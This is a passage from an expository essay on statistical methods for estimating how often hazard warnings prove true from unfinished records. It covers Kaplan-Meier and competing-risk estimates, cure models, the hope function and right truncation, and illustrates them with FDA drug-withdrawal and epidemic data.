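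This precision takes decades to achieve. Someone who wanted to know in 1971 how far to trust the current warnings would have had to wait until 2004 for Mazur's answer, while people remained exposed to whichever hazards were real. His answer is also based on older conditions, since most of the warnings he studied came before the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency, and companies now test many products in ways they did not in the 1950s.

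Mazur recognises that acting early can also do harm. If a warning turns out to be false, governments waste money, frighten people for nothing and lose some of the trust they will need when the next hazard appears.

He therefore looked for early signs that could separate true warnings from false ones. According to Resources, warnings were more often valid when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often valid when there were no other health scares in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. These patterns come from only 31 cases, and one of the most important did not fit them. Rachel Carson, who made the dangers of the pesticide DDT famous in 1962, was writing as a journalist outside any research institution, for readers who had recently heard about both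 the cranberries and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

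## Estimating the share of warnings that will prove true from an unfinished record

Mazur's count was simple because he had waited decades to see how the warnings turned out. Doctors running a trial and engineers testing a new part can rarely wait that long, so they use methods that include unfinished cases without guessing how each one will end. The same methods can adjust a tally of warnings for large differences in their ages. But no method can show what happens to warnings at ages none of them has reached.

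### How the Kaplan-Meier method uses unfinished cases

In 1958 Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, described the method that now carries their names. It breaks a long wait into short steps. Each time a case has its outcome, the analyst works out what share of the cases still under observation came through that moment without one, and then multiplies these shares together:

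S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the number of cases that have their outcome at age tᵢ, nᵢ is the number under observation just before tᵢ, and the product covers every such age up to t. An unfinished case counts in nᵢ until its observation ends.

Kaplan and Meier gave an example with eight items on test. Four fail, at 0.8, 3.1, 5.4 and 9.2 months. The other four leave the test still working, at 1.0, 2.7, 7.0 and 12.1 months. Seven of the eight remain after the first failure. Two items then leave, so five are under observation at the second failure and four remain after it, which makes the surviving share 7/8 × 4/5, or 70 per cent. The third failure reduces it to 52.5 per cent and the fourth to about 26 per cent. The estimated share of failures is therefore 74 per cent, higher than the four out of eight in a plain count, mainly because two of the working items left so early. After 12.1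 months, when the last item leaves, the surviving share can be placed only between zero and 26 per cent.

### Drug dangers that emerged after approval

Drugs are a good test of the method because each has a known approval date and some of their dangers take decades to emerge. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covers the 548 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10.2 per cent) had gained a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or had left the market for safety reasons. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of either event in a drug's first 25 years was 20 per cent.

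The plain count is so much lower because it treats every drug without a warning as safe, even a new one. Drugs approved in 1998 had been on sale for about two years. That was long enough for some dangers to show, since the painkiller benoxaprofen left the market after about four months. But pemoline, a stimulant approved in January 1975, got its warning about liver damage only after almost 23 years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses the 1998 drugs for their first two years and relies on older drugs for later years. The estimate for the last of those years is fragile because only drugs from the mid-1970s had been on sale for close to 25 years.

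*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) extended the record to drugs approved up to 2009. Of 748 drugs, 114 (15.2 per cent) had received black-box warnings and 32 (4.3 per cent) had left the market for safety reasons, according to The Hospitalist's *Expediting drug approvals may compromise safety*. Even if no drug appears in both groups, together they make up less than 20 per cent of the total. Yet newer drugs had an estimated one-in-three chance of a black-box warning or safety withdrawal within 25 years, according to *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014), a press release from Public Citizen, a consumer group whose researchers took part in the study.

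### Why refutation needs its own column

Regulators never declare a drug finally safe, so these studies had only one kind of outcome to follow. But a warning can be either vindicated or refuted, and statisticians call such mutually exclusive outcomes competing risks. To apply the Kaplan-Meier method to vindication alone, a scorer has to treat refuted warnings as censored, as if they might still come true at the same rate as the open ones.

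Surgeons have the same problem when they estimate how long artificial hips last, because many patients die first. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with five patients. One dies after three years, one needs a new hip after five, one dies after seven, and two are alive with their first hip after ten. The Kaplan-Meier method drops the first patient at death, so it counts one failure among four people, or 25 per cent. But only one of the five needed a new hip, which is 20 per cent. In a Danish register of 84,843 operations, the Kaplan-Meier estimate at five years was 4.3 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent when patients who died stayed in the count. By ten years more patients had died, and the gap had widened to 8.5 against 7.2 per cent.

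Both figures can be useful for hip implants. A patient choosing surgery may want to know how long the implant will last if she lives, and a health service wants to know how many repeat operations to expect. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes the Kaplan-Meier figure as the risk "as if nothing else could happen before". For warnings, it makes little sense to calculate the risk as if refutation could not happen, because refutation means that official bodies have accepted that the harm is absent, not that the wait for it was cut short.

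The right measure is cumulative incidence, the estimated share of all warnings that have reached one particular outcome by a given age. The usual way to calculate it is the Aalen-Johansen method, named after the statisticians Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen. For vindication the formula is

F_V(t) = Σ S(tᵢ−) × vᵢ / nᵢ,

where S(tᵢ−) is the estimated share of warnings with no verdict of either kind just before age tᵢ, vᵢ is the number vindicated at that age, and nᵢ is the number under observation. The sum covers every age up to t. Replacing vᵢ with the number refuted gives the cumulative incidence of refutation.

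### Ten warnings worked through

Suppose a scorer has ten warnings. Official bodies vindicated three of them 5, 15 and 30 years after they were issued, and refuted two after 10 and 20 years. The other five are still unresolved after 8, 12, 25, 35 and 40 years.

| Age | Verdict | Warnings under observation | No verdict just before | Added to vindicated | Added to refuted | No verdict just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
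| 5 | Vindicated | 10 | 100% | 10.0% | | 90.0% |
| 10 | Refuted | 8 | 90.0% | | 11.3% | 78.8% |
| 15 | Vindicated | 6 | 78.8% | 13.1% | | 65.6% |
| 20 | Refuted | 5 | 65.6% | | 13.1% | 52.5% |
| 30 | Vindicated | 3 | 52.5% | 17.5% | | 35.0% |

By year 30 the cumulative incidence is 41 per cent for vindication and 24 per cent for refutation, leaving 35 per cent of warnings open.

The additions grow down the table because each open warning's weight passes to the older ones when its record ends, whereas warnings with verdicts keep theirs. All ten start with a weight of 10 per cent. The weight of the warning open at age 8 is divided equally among the eight still under observation, which rise to 11.25 per cent each. The weight of the warning open at 12 is then divided among the six that remain, and that of the one open at 25 among the last three.

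If the scorer instead treats the two refutations as censored, the Kaplan-Meier method also redistributes the weight of each refuted warning among the warnings still being followed. The estimated share not vindicated is then 9/10 × 5/6 × 2/3 = 1/2, so the estimated share vindicated is 50 per cent.

| Method | Vindicated |
|---|---|
| Open warnings called false | 30% |
| Open warnings dropped | 60% |
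| Open warnings called true | 80% |
| Kaplan-Meier, refutations treated as censored | 50% |
| Cumulative incidence by year 30 | 41% |

The 41 per cent is lower than most of the other figures partly because it estimates only how many warnings official bodies vindicate within 30 years, not how many ever turn out true. The other 59 per cent should not all be counted as false, since they include open warnings as well as refuted ones. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* cautions against a similar misreading in medicine. The base rate could range from 41 per cent, if every warning still open at year 30 later failed, to 76 per cent, if they all came true.

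With ten cases, chance alone makes the estimate very imprecise. The standard error of the 41 per cent estimate is about 19 percentage points, so a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 77 per cent, though that calculation is crude for so small a set. If the warning vindicated at year 30 were still open, the estimate would drop from 41 to 23 per cent. The scorer would need about 135 warnings with the same pattern of outcomes to reach a margin of ten points either way.

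### Harms that people prevented

Sometimes people act on a warning before anyone can confirm the harm. If factories give up a suspect chemical after two years, the disease it might have caused may never appear, and official bodies have little reason to rule on whether the chemical was harmful. Leaving the warning open would imply that a verdict may still come, while calling it refuted would count a successful response against the people who asked for it. It is better to treat averted harm as a third outcome that competes with confirmation and refutation.

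Suppose that the warning refuted at year 10 in the example had instead led people to prevent the harm. The cumulative incidence of vindication stays at 41 per cent, with 13 per cent refuted, 11 per cent averted and 35 per cent open. The 41 per cent estimates how often warned-of harms appear. Adding the averted harm gives 52 per cent, which estimates how often warnings are about real dangers. Treating the averted case as censored gives 45 per cent, but that is right only if warnings that led to prevention are as likely to be true as the ones still open. They are probably more likely to be true, because people tend to act on the warnings with the best evidence.

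This category is easy to abuse because anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the harm. The scorer therefore needs separate evidence that harm was on its way. The measured fall in nitrosamines provided some evidence of this for nitrites in bacon. The CFC warning doesn't have to be placed in this category because it already counts as vindicated.

Ignoring a rival outcome can also make people misread why a rate of harm is low. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, reanalysed the records of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone-marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A model that treated these deaths as censored put the share who would never relapse at 87 per cent for patients over 30 and 84 per cent for younger ones. The difference was within the range of chance, but it made the older patients look slightly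 better protected, when in fact many more of them had died before they could relapse. Similarly, if governments often act early on the warnings in a field, those warnings could appear to have been mostly false alarms.

### Estimating how many warnings will never come true

Because refutations are so rare, it would help to estimate the number of false warnings without them. Mixture cure models seem to offer a way. Doctors use them for diseases in which some patients will never relapse, so the curve of patients without a relapse levels off above zero. Applied to warnings, the model is

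S_V(t) = (1 − π) + π × S_true(t),

where S_V(t) is the share of all warnings not vindicated by age t, π is the share that are true, and S_true(t) is the share of the true ones that still await confirmation. As t grows, S_true(t) falls to zero and the curve settles at 1 − π, the share that will never come true.

This works only if the record is longer than the longest lag. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that otherwise the data cannot show whether a late case with no event is cured or just slow. For example, if official bodies have confirmed 10 per cent of a set of warnings by year 10 and 20 per cent by year 20, when the record ends, at least three very different histories fit those figures.

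| Share of warnings that are true | True warnings confirmed by year 10 | True warnings confirmed by year 20 | All warnings confirmed by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | one half | all | 20% |
| 40% | one quarter | one half | 20% |
| 80% | one eighth | one quarter | 20% |

The three histories can match in every year up to the twentieth and still lead to base rates of 20, 40 and 80 per cent.

Software will still produce an estimate if the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of lags. Suppose every unconfirmed true warning has the same chance of confirmation each year, so confirmations shrink by a constant factor from one decade to the next. Of 100 warnings, official bodies confirm 12 in the first decade. If they confirm 6 in the second, the series is 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, which adds up to 24 true warnings. If they confirm 8, the total is 36, and if they confirm 10, it is 72, so four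 more confirmations in the second decade triple the estimated share of true warnings.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a check that would catch this. It divides the estimated share of true cases still unconfirmed at the end of the record by the share of all cases still unconfirmed, and accepts the model only if the result is below 0.05. For the three totals of 24, 36 and 72, the results are about 0.30, 0.56 and 0.89, so the check would reject all three. They also cite a study that fitted cure models to six cancer trials, each at two dates. The early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in no predictable direction.

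Passing the checks does not guarantee a correct estimate either. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 cases in which the risk rises and falls in waves but everyone eventually has the event, so the true cured share is zero. When they ended observation between times 2 and 3, during a lull in risk, standard tests indicated a cured group and sufficient follow-up, and the model estimated the cured share at about 55 per cent. When they extended observation to another lull, between times 6 and 7, the tests again indicated both, and the estimate fell to 25 per cent.

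Putter and Andersen concede that the wave pattern was artificial, but verdicts on warnings do come in bursts because official bodies review a subject only occasionally. The leaded petrol warning went almost half a century without a verdict, and a scorer could easily have mistaken that gap for a permanent plateau.

Mixing different kinds of warning creates a further problem. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025), a record that is long enough for a whole set may be too short for some groups within it. If a set contained mostly warnings about epidemics due next winter and a few about slow poisons, the epidemic warnings would be resolved within a year or two. The curve would then flatten while the poisons were still causing undetected harm.

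The lag for leaded petrol suggests that a cure model for slow-acting harms needs at least 48 years of follow-up. It may need more, because some lags may be longer than any known so far. Tests of whether follow-up is sufficient do not show how much more is needed when it falls short, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) tries to estimate. But its estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of lags, which is hard to check with a short record.

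### Do recent warnings resemble old ones?

The Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen methods use old cases to estimate the later years of recent ones. In the ten-warning example, the entire estimate for ages 25 to 30 comes from three warnings that are at least 30 years old. If conditions have changed, younger warnings may prove true at a different rate when they reach that age. Kaplan and Meier gave the example of a surgical technique that changed five years before the analysis, so only recent patients had the new operation.

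It is hard to tell whether this has happened even with drugs, which have unusually good records. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from manufacturers to speed up its reviews. Frank and colleagues found that, at up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law had gained a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. They could not establish that the law was the cause. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) had found no statistically significant difference in black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. Its data ended in early 2006, when the newer drugs had had less time to show problems, and did not include withdrawals.

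The older drugs also give reason for caution about the method. Lasser and colleagues had estimated a 20 per cent risk over 25 years, yet Frank and colleagues found 21.2 per cent within 16 years among drugs approved before the law, many of which were in both studies. The two teams may have counted somewhat differently. It is also plausible that the FDA began issuing black-box warnings more readily after 2000. That would have raised the rate for drugs of every age, and no calculation on data that ended in 2000 could have allowed for it.

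The lags for warnings about technology could be getting shorter or longer. Scientists now monitor air, food and blood far more closely than they did in 1925, which should shorten the lags. But the most obvious poisons may already be known, in which case the remaining true warnings will tend to concern subtler harms that take longer to prove. A scorer with enough cases can check by grouping the warnings by decade of issue and comparing the groups at the same age, but ten warnings are far too few for this.

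### Does being open depend on being true?

These methods also require that the reason a record ends is unrelated to how the case would have turned out. This assumption is usually reasonable when a scorer ends every record on the same day, because the date has no connection with the truth of any particular warning. It fails if warnings from one period were true more often than those from another.

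The greater danger comes from warnings that people stop following. Journalists may lose interest in a false alarm long before any official body rejects it, and a company facing a true one may withdraw the product and end the research. The warning then stays unresolved in the record, and the age at which it was last observed is a clue to whether it would have proved true. In the ten-warning example, suppose that the warnings last observed at ages 8 and 12 were dropped because they were about to fail. Counting both as refuted at those ages lowers the share vindicated by year 30 from 41 to 33 per cent. If they were instead dropped just before they were proved right, the share would be 53 per cent.

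Kaplan and Meier pointed out that a list of ages and outcomes can never reveal this problem, because a model in which records end independently of the outcome will always fit the list. The scorer needs outside information, such as why people stopped studying the harm. How widely a technology is used may also matter. Begosh and colleagues found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to get black-box warnings, perhaps because rare side effects show up only when many people take a drug. Warnings about little-used technologies could therefore stay unresolved for lack of evidence, and comparing them with warnings about widely used ones would be misleading.

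### Using only warnings past a fixed age

A simpler remedy is to choose an age, say 30 years, and score only warnings issued at least that long ago, so that all of them have had the same minimum time to be resolved. Mazur did roughly this. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of injury treatments that first worked in small rodents, used only publications from 1990 to 2010 so that the treatments would have 15 to 35 years on the market.

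The age limit has to apply to resolved warnings as well as open ones. Suppose five of the ten example warnings are at least 30 years old: two vindicated at years 15 and 30, one refuted at year 10, and two still open at years 35 and 40. By age 30, 40 per cent of these were vindicated, 20 per cent were refuted and 40 per cent were open, close to the cumulative incidence. If the scorer also kept the two younger warnings with verdicts, only 29 per cent would appear open, because the sample would include young warnings that were resolved quickly but exclude equally young ones that are still open.

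Kaplan and Meier showed how large this mistake can be. In their example, researchers test 100 items for two years, and 30 survive the first year and 15 survive both. They test another 1,000 for only one year, and 250 survive. The fixed-age rule uses only the first batch and puts two-year survival at 15 per cent. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies first-year survival in the two batches combined (280 of 1,100) by second-year survival in the first batch (15 of 30), which gives 12.7 per cent. Leaving out the second batch's 250 survivors but keeping its 750 failures gives 15 out of 850, or 1.8 per cent, which Kaplan and Meier called "an absurd result".

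Using both batches reduces the standard error from about 3.6 percentage points to 2.4, so the fixed-age rule discards useful information. But it has the advantage of not joining the early years of one group to the later years of another. When groups differ, the fixed-age figure is still an average of the groups' actual rates, apart from chance error, whereas the Kaplan-Meier figure can fall outside the range of those rates.

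Even at a fixed age, the result depends on what counts as a harm, and this choice changed it far more than any of the statistical corrections did. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* describes a study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, all on the market for at least six years. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had left the market, gained a black-box warning or prompted a public safety announcement. Announcements are a milder step, so that figure is not comparable with the 20 per cent from 2002. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs had some safety action after approval, but only six gained a boxed warning.

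The age also has to be high enough. At 30 years, two of the four main historical warnings, on asbestos and leaded petrol, would still have been open. Both would have been resolved under a limit above 48 years, but in 2026 that limit would exclude every warning issued after 1978. For most sets of warnings, it is better to report cumulative incidence together with the share still open, and to use the fixed-age figure from the oldest warnings as a check. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, recent warnings probably no longer follow the same pattern as old ones, and the later years of the cumulative estimate deserve little trust.

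## How the credibility of an open warning should change as years pass

Cumulative incidence describes a set of warnings, but someone assessing a single open warning needs to know how far to lower their belief in it after ten or thirty years without a verdict. The same arithmetic applies to searching for a lost object, where it is easier to follow.

### A letter that may be in the desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a person looking for a letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80 per cent of the time and leaves them somewhere else the rest of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The person opens four drawers and finds nothing.

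Out of 100 such letters, ten would be in each of the desk's eight drawers and twenty would be elsewhere. Finding the first four drawers empty rules out forty letters and leaves sixty. Forty of those sixty are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is there has fallen from 80 to 67 per cent. But ten are in the fifth drawer, so the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33 per cent.

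In general, if p is the chance at the start that the letter is in the desk, n is the number of drawers and i is the number already searched,

chance that it is in the desk = p(n − i) / (n − pi),

chance that it is in the next drawer = p / (n − pi).

Falk and her colleagues gave this problem, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus, to 61 American students. Each student answered one question about the whole search and one about the next step. Nobody who was asked for numbers got them right, and only 12 students correctly said whether each chance would rise or fall. On 66 per cent of the forms, the student treated one of the two chances as fixed. Some kept the desk at 80 per cent however many drawers were empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10 per cent and subtracted ten points from the desk's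 80 for every empty one. After four empty drawers, this method gives 40 per cent, but the right answer is 67 per cent.

People can misjudge an old warning either by believing it as firmly as on the day it appeared or by marking it down by a fixed amount every year.

Students did better on a version of the puzzle in which the desk had ten drawers, the letter was certainly in one of them, and two were locked. A third of the answers were right in one survey, and just over half in another. Yet none of these students could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. Falk and colleagues suspected that the locked drawers had no obvious counterpart in a story about waiting. Open warnings also involve waiting, so people's intuitions about them are probably no better.

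### From drawers to years

For a warning, each year without a verdict is like an empty drawer, but false warnings can also leave the search when official bodies refute them. The chance that a warning is true, given that it is still open at age t, is

P(true | open at t) = pS(t) / [pS(t) + (1 − p)G(t)].

Here p is the chance, at the time of issue, that the warning is true, S(t) is the chance that a true warning is still unproven at age t, and G(t) is the chance that a false one is still unrefuted. The numerator is the share of warnings that are true and still open, and the denominator is the share that are still open. Doctors use the same formula with G(t) = 1 to estimate the chance that a patient who has not relapsed will eventually do so. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli, 2026) gives the formula in that form.

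The starting chance p has to be estimated from the record of similar warnings, which is difficult when some of those cases are unfinished. Suppose that p is 40 per cent, that official bodies never refute false warnings, so G(t) stays at 1, and that an unproven true warning has the same chance of being proven each year, which makes the lag exponential. The results then depend on the median lag, the time by which half of true warnings have been proven.

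| Years open | Chance of being true, median lag 5 years | Chance of being true, median lag 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 25% | 37% |
| 10 | 14% | 35% |
| 20 | 4% | 30% |
| 30 | 1% | 25% |

After ten years, a warning about a fast-acting harm has lost almost two-thirds of its credibility, while a warning about a slow-acting one has lost about an eighth. After thirty years, the warning about the slow-acting harm still has a one-in-four chance of being true.

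With exponential lags, unlike in the desk search, the chance of success at the next step falls over time. Falk and her colleagues also consider a search like this, in which an absent-minded professor forgets which drawers she has already opened. After four failed tries, the chance that her letter is in the desk has fallen to 70 per cent, and the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 10 to just under 9 per cent. Similarly, with a median lag of thirty years, the chance that official bodies will prove the warning within the next decade is about 8 per cent at the start and 5 per cent thirty years later, if it is still unproven.

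If lags are instead spread evenly over forty years, the chance that the warning is true falls from 40 to 14 per cent after thirty years without proof. But any proof must now come within ten years, so the chance of proof in the next decade has risen from 10 to 14 per cent. A sceptic who says the warning is probably false can therefore agree with a believer who says proof is more likely in the coming decade than it was in the first.

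In practice nobody knows the median lag exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be five years or thirty. The chance that the warning is true is then 26 per cent after ten years without proof and 15 per cent after thirty. If the warning is true, the chance that the median lag is thirty years rises from 50 per cent to 76 per cent after ten years and 97 per cent after thirty, because a quick harm would probably have appeared by then. Each further year without proof therefore lowers the warning's credibility less than the early years did.

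### Years in which nobody could have found the harm

A lack of proof counts against a warning only if proof could have appeared by then. When a disease takes at least twenty years to appear, S(t) stays at 1 for twenty years after exposure begins, and the lack of proof in that time should not lower the warning's credibility at all. The next table compares two harms with the same median lag of thirty years, again with p at 40 per cent and no refutations. One harm can be proven at any time, while the other cannot be proven for the first twenty years, after which half of the true warnings about it are proven within ten years.

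| Years open | Proof possible from the start | No proof possible for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 30% | 40% |
| 30 | 25% | 25% |
| 40 | 21% | 14% |

The warning about the delayed harm keeps its full credibility for longer, but then loses it faster. Its defenders can fairly ask critics to wait twenty years. By year forty, their case is weaker than that of the other warning's defenders, because half of true warnings of this kind should have been proven by year thirty and three-quarters by year forty.

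Emery Hayhurst's argument from 27 months of leaded petrol sales fails this test. By then S(t) would have been close to zero for acute poisoning but was still close to 1 for the slow accumulation that Yandell Henderson had described.

The minimum wait for harm to appear starts at exposure, and a warning may come much later. When Lucy Deane wrote about asbestos in 1898, some of the disease could already be found. Someone defending a warning therefore can't restart the full latency period from the date it was issued.

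Years without evidence of harm also count against a warning only to the extent that somebody is looking for the harm. Falk and colleagues point out that a searcher may miss a letter in a drawer she has opened. Suppose the chance that the letter is in the desk starts at 80 per cent. After four apparently empty drawers, it falls to 67 per cent if her search is perfect, to 75 per cent if she misses half of the letters, and only to 79 per cent if she misses nine in ten. Leaded petrol was close to this last case in the decades after 1926, because nobody in government did the follow-up research. A scorer should count years of competent research, which may be far fewer than the calendar years.

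Averted harm also keeps S(t) high. Suppose people act early enough to prevent a quarter of the harms that true warnings describe, and the scorer, unable to identify these cases, leaves them open. S(t) then never falls below 0.25. With p at 40 per cent and no refutations, the chance that an open warning concerned a real danger never drops below 14 per cent.

### When an open warning gains credibility

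So far official bodies have never refuted anything. Suppose instead that they refute half of all false warnings within ten years, so that G(10) is 0.5. With a median lag of thirty years for true warnings, S(10) is 0.79, and the chance that a ten-year-old open warning is true is

0.4 × 0.79 / (0.4 × 0.79 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 51 per cent.

The warning has become more credible with age, although nobody has found new evidence for it. Over that time, half of the false warnings like it were ruled out and only a fifth of the true ones were proven, so true warnings now make up a larger share of those still open.

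The reason is easier to see in the odds, the chance that a warning is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds now = odds at the start × S(t) / G(t).

An open warning becomes less credible over time only when true warnings are confirmed faster than false ones are refuted. If both are resolved at the same rate, the wait is no evidence either way. With a median lag of five years for true warnings, S(10), the share of them still open after ten years, is 0.25. The chance that the warning in the example is true therefore falls to 25 per cent, even if half of the false warnings have been refuted by then.

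If the scorer relies on a body such as IARC, which no longer has a category for refuted cancer warnings, G(t) stays at 1 and an open warning can only lose credibility. This is less unfair to the warning than it may seem, because false warnings remain open and accumulate alongside it.

The formula uses only the fact that a warning is open, but a scorer often knows more. For mobile phones and brain tumours, the large studies that found no harm lower the warning's credibility much more than 28 years without a verdict do. The formula is most useful when nobody has done such studies.

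### Why recent lags look short

To use the formula, a scorer needs S(t). The obvious source, a list of harms that official bodies have already proven, leaves out recent warnings with long lags because a harm is listed only once somebody has proven it.

This is right truncation. A right-censored case is at least in the record, but a truncated one is missing altogether.

Counting only cases that have already ended can greatly understate how long an outcome takes. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, examined 304 people in Britain who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. People who fell ill on 20 March were included only if they died within about 16 days, and those who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within about five. The average time from first symptoms to death in this group was 7.1 days. After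 correction for the cutoff, estimates from one standard model ranged from 19 to 36 days.

Smaller errors can matter too. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an estimate of the time from coronavirus infection to first symptoms that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 after correction. The uncorrected figure implied that a ten-day quarantine would catch 99 per cent of cases, when catching that many would really have taken fourteen days.

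A list of proven harms can make the usual delay look too short, and this error favours sceptics of open warnings. If the harms on the list seem to have taken five years to be proven, a warning that has been open for fifteen years looks very unlikely to be confirmed. But the delay may look that short only because slower harms of the same age have not yet been proven and added to the list.

### 462 withdrawn medicines

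The largest list of lags for one kind of product comes from medicine. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched for medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1950 and 2014 because of side effects. For each medicine, they looked up the first published report of the side effect.

| | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
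|---|---|---|
| Median years from launch to first report | 8 | 4 |
| Median years from first report to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
| Median years from launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

The middle row is closest to the lag of a warning, although a withdrawal is an action, not accepted proof of harm. In 71 per cent of cases, the best evidence behind the withdrawal was a set of individual case reports, and 179 of the medicines were withdrawn in only one country. The lags also varied widely, with the middle half of all 462 medicines ranging from one year to 15.

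Regulators may not have become twice as fast after 1960, because the list is cut off at both ends and both cuts exaggerate any speeding up. A side effect first reported in 2006 could be on the list only if the medicine was withdrawn within eight years. One first reported in 1935 would normally be included only if the medicine stayed on sale for at least another 15 years, because the search began with withdrawals in 1950. The list therefore leaves out slow recent cases and fast old ones. Statisticians call this double truncation, and *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) describes the same problem in American records of AIDS caught from blood transfusions.

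Some of the improvement is probably real. First reports now come sooner after launch, and Onakpoya and his colleagues suggest this is because more patients take each new drug than before and doctors have better systems for reporting side effects. But they found that the time from first report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten among medicines launched after 1960. This finding is more informative than the drop from six years to three, because right truncation would make recent lags look shorter even if nothing had changed. Since the lags showed no steady decline despite this bias, regulators probably did not become much faster at acting on reports.

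Onakpoya and colleagues also note that more than 80 per cent of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole list. They take this as a sign of general improvement since the thalidomide disaster. But if the 1985 cut-off refers to the year of withdrawal, the difference may reflect what Charniga and colleagues call dynamical bias, which makes lags look shorter when the number of first reports is growing. For example, if half of all lags were two years and half were twenty, and the number of first reports doubled every decade, withdrawals in 2000 would come from the reports of 1998 and 1980. There would be about three and a half times as many reports from 1998, so 78 per cent of the withdrawals would have the short lag. Right truncation also makes lags look shorter, but it would not apply here, since a medicine withdrawn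 in 1990 could have a first report from any earlier year.

A smaller study by the same researchers lists the dates for each drug, so readers can check how much truncation matters. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, covered 25 slimming drugs and searched up to the end of 2015. They give a median of 11 years from first report to withdrawal, but the median for the 24 drugs with both dates in their table is four years. The most recent first report was in 2006, so the search covered at least nine years after every first report.

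| First report of harm | Median lag, all drugs | Median lag, drugs withdrawn within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 14 years (9 drugs) | 0 years (4 drugs) |
| 1970 to 1989 | 4 years (9 drugs) | 3 years (7 drugs) |
| 1990 onwards | 2 years (6 drugs) | 2 years (6 drugs) |

The median lag in the middle column shrinks sharply, but this trend disappears when each group includes only lags short enough that every drug had time to show them. The shrinking median is therefore poor evidence that regulators became faster. They may still have done so, since the groups are tiny and three of the latest drugs had 18 years or more in which a long lag could have appeared.

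### Correcting for the missing slow cases

Restricting every group to the same window makes the comparison fair but discards the long lags, which matter most for S(t). A better correction works backwards in time. It starts with the longest lag on the list and calculates what share of the cases that could have shown a lag that long actually did. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* describes how Lagakos and colleagues used this approach for AIDS after blood transfusions. Insurers need it too, because at any date some accidents have happened but have not yet led to claims. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) reverses time in the same way to estimate how long claims take to arrive.

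Suppose people issue 30 true warnings in each of 1960, 1990 and 2008. In each group, ten are proven after two years, ten after ten years and ten after thirty. In 2014, a scorer lists the harms proven so far.

| Year of warning | Proven after 2 years | Proven after 10 years | Proven after 30 years | Average lag on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 years |
| 1990 | 10 | 10 | not yet | 6 years |
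| 2008 | 10 | not yet | not yet | 2 years |

The average lag appears to fall from 14 years to two, although nothing has changed. Half of the harms on the whole list have the shortest lag, while the true share is a third.

To correct this, the scorer starts with the thirty-year lag. Only the 1960 warnings are old enough to show it, and ten of those 30 did, so one third of all lags are thirty years and two-thirds are shorter. The scorer then turns to the ten-year lag, which the warnings of both 1960 and 1990 are old enough to show. Among them, 40 had lags of ten years or less, and 20 of those had lags of exactly ten years. So half of the remaining two-thirds, or one third of all lags, are ten years, and the final third are two years, which are the correct shares that the original list obscured.

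It works only because the list includes 1960. Without those warnings, the scorer would conclude that half of all harms take two years and half take ten, and would have no evidence of the thirty-year group. Seaman and colleagues stress that no list can show what share of lags are longer than the longest one it could have recorded. The scorer can estimate that share by assuming a shape for the distribution, but this has the same weakness as in cure models. For the COVID-19 deaths, the estimated share of people who took more than 30 days to die ranged from 21 to 88 per cent, depending on the model and method.

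Reversing time also assumes that the lags have not changed. If proof now comes faster, the correction will combine the long lags of old warnings with the short lags of new ones, and a recent warning will seem to deserve more patience than it does.

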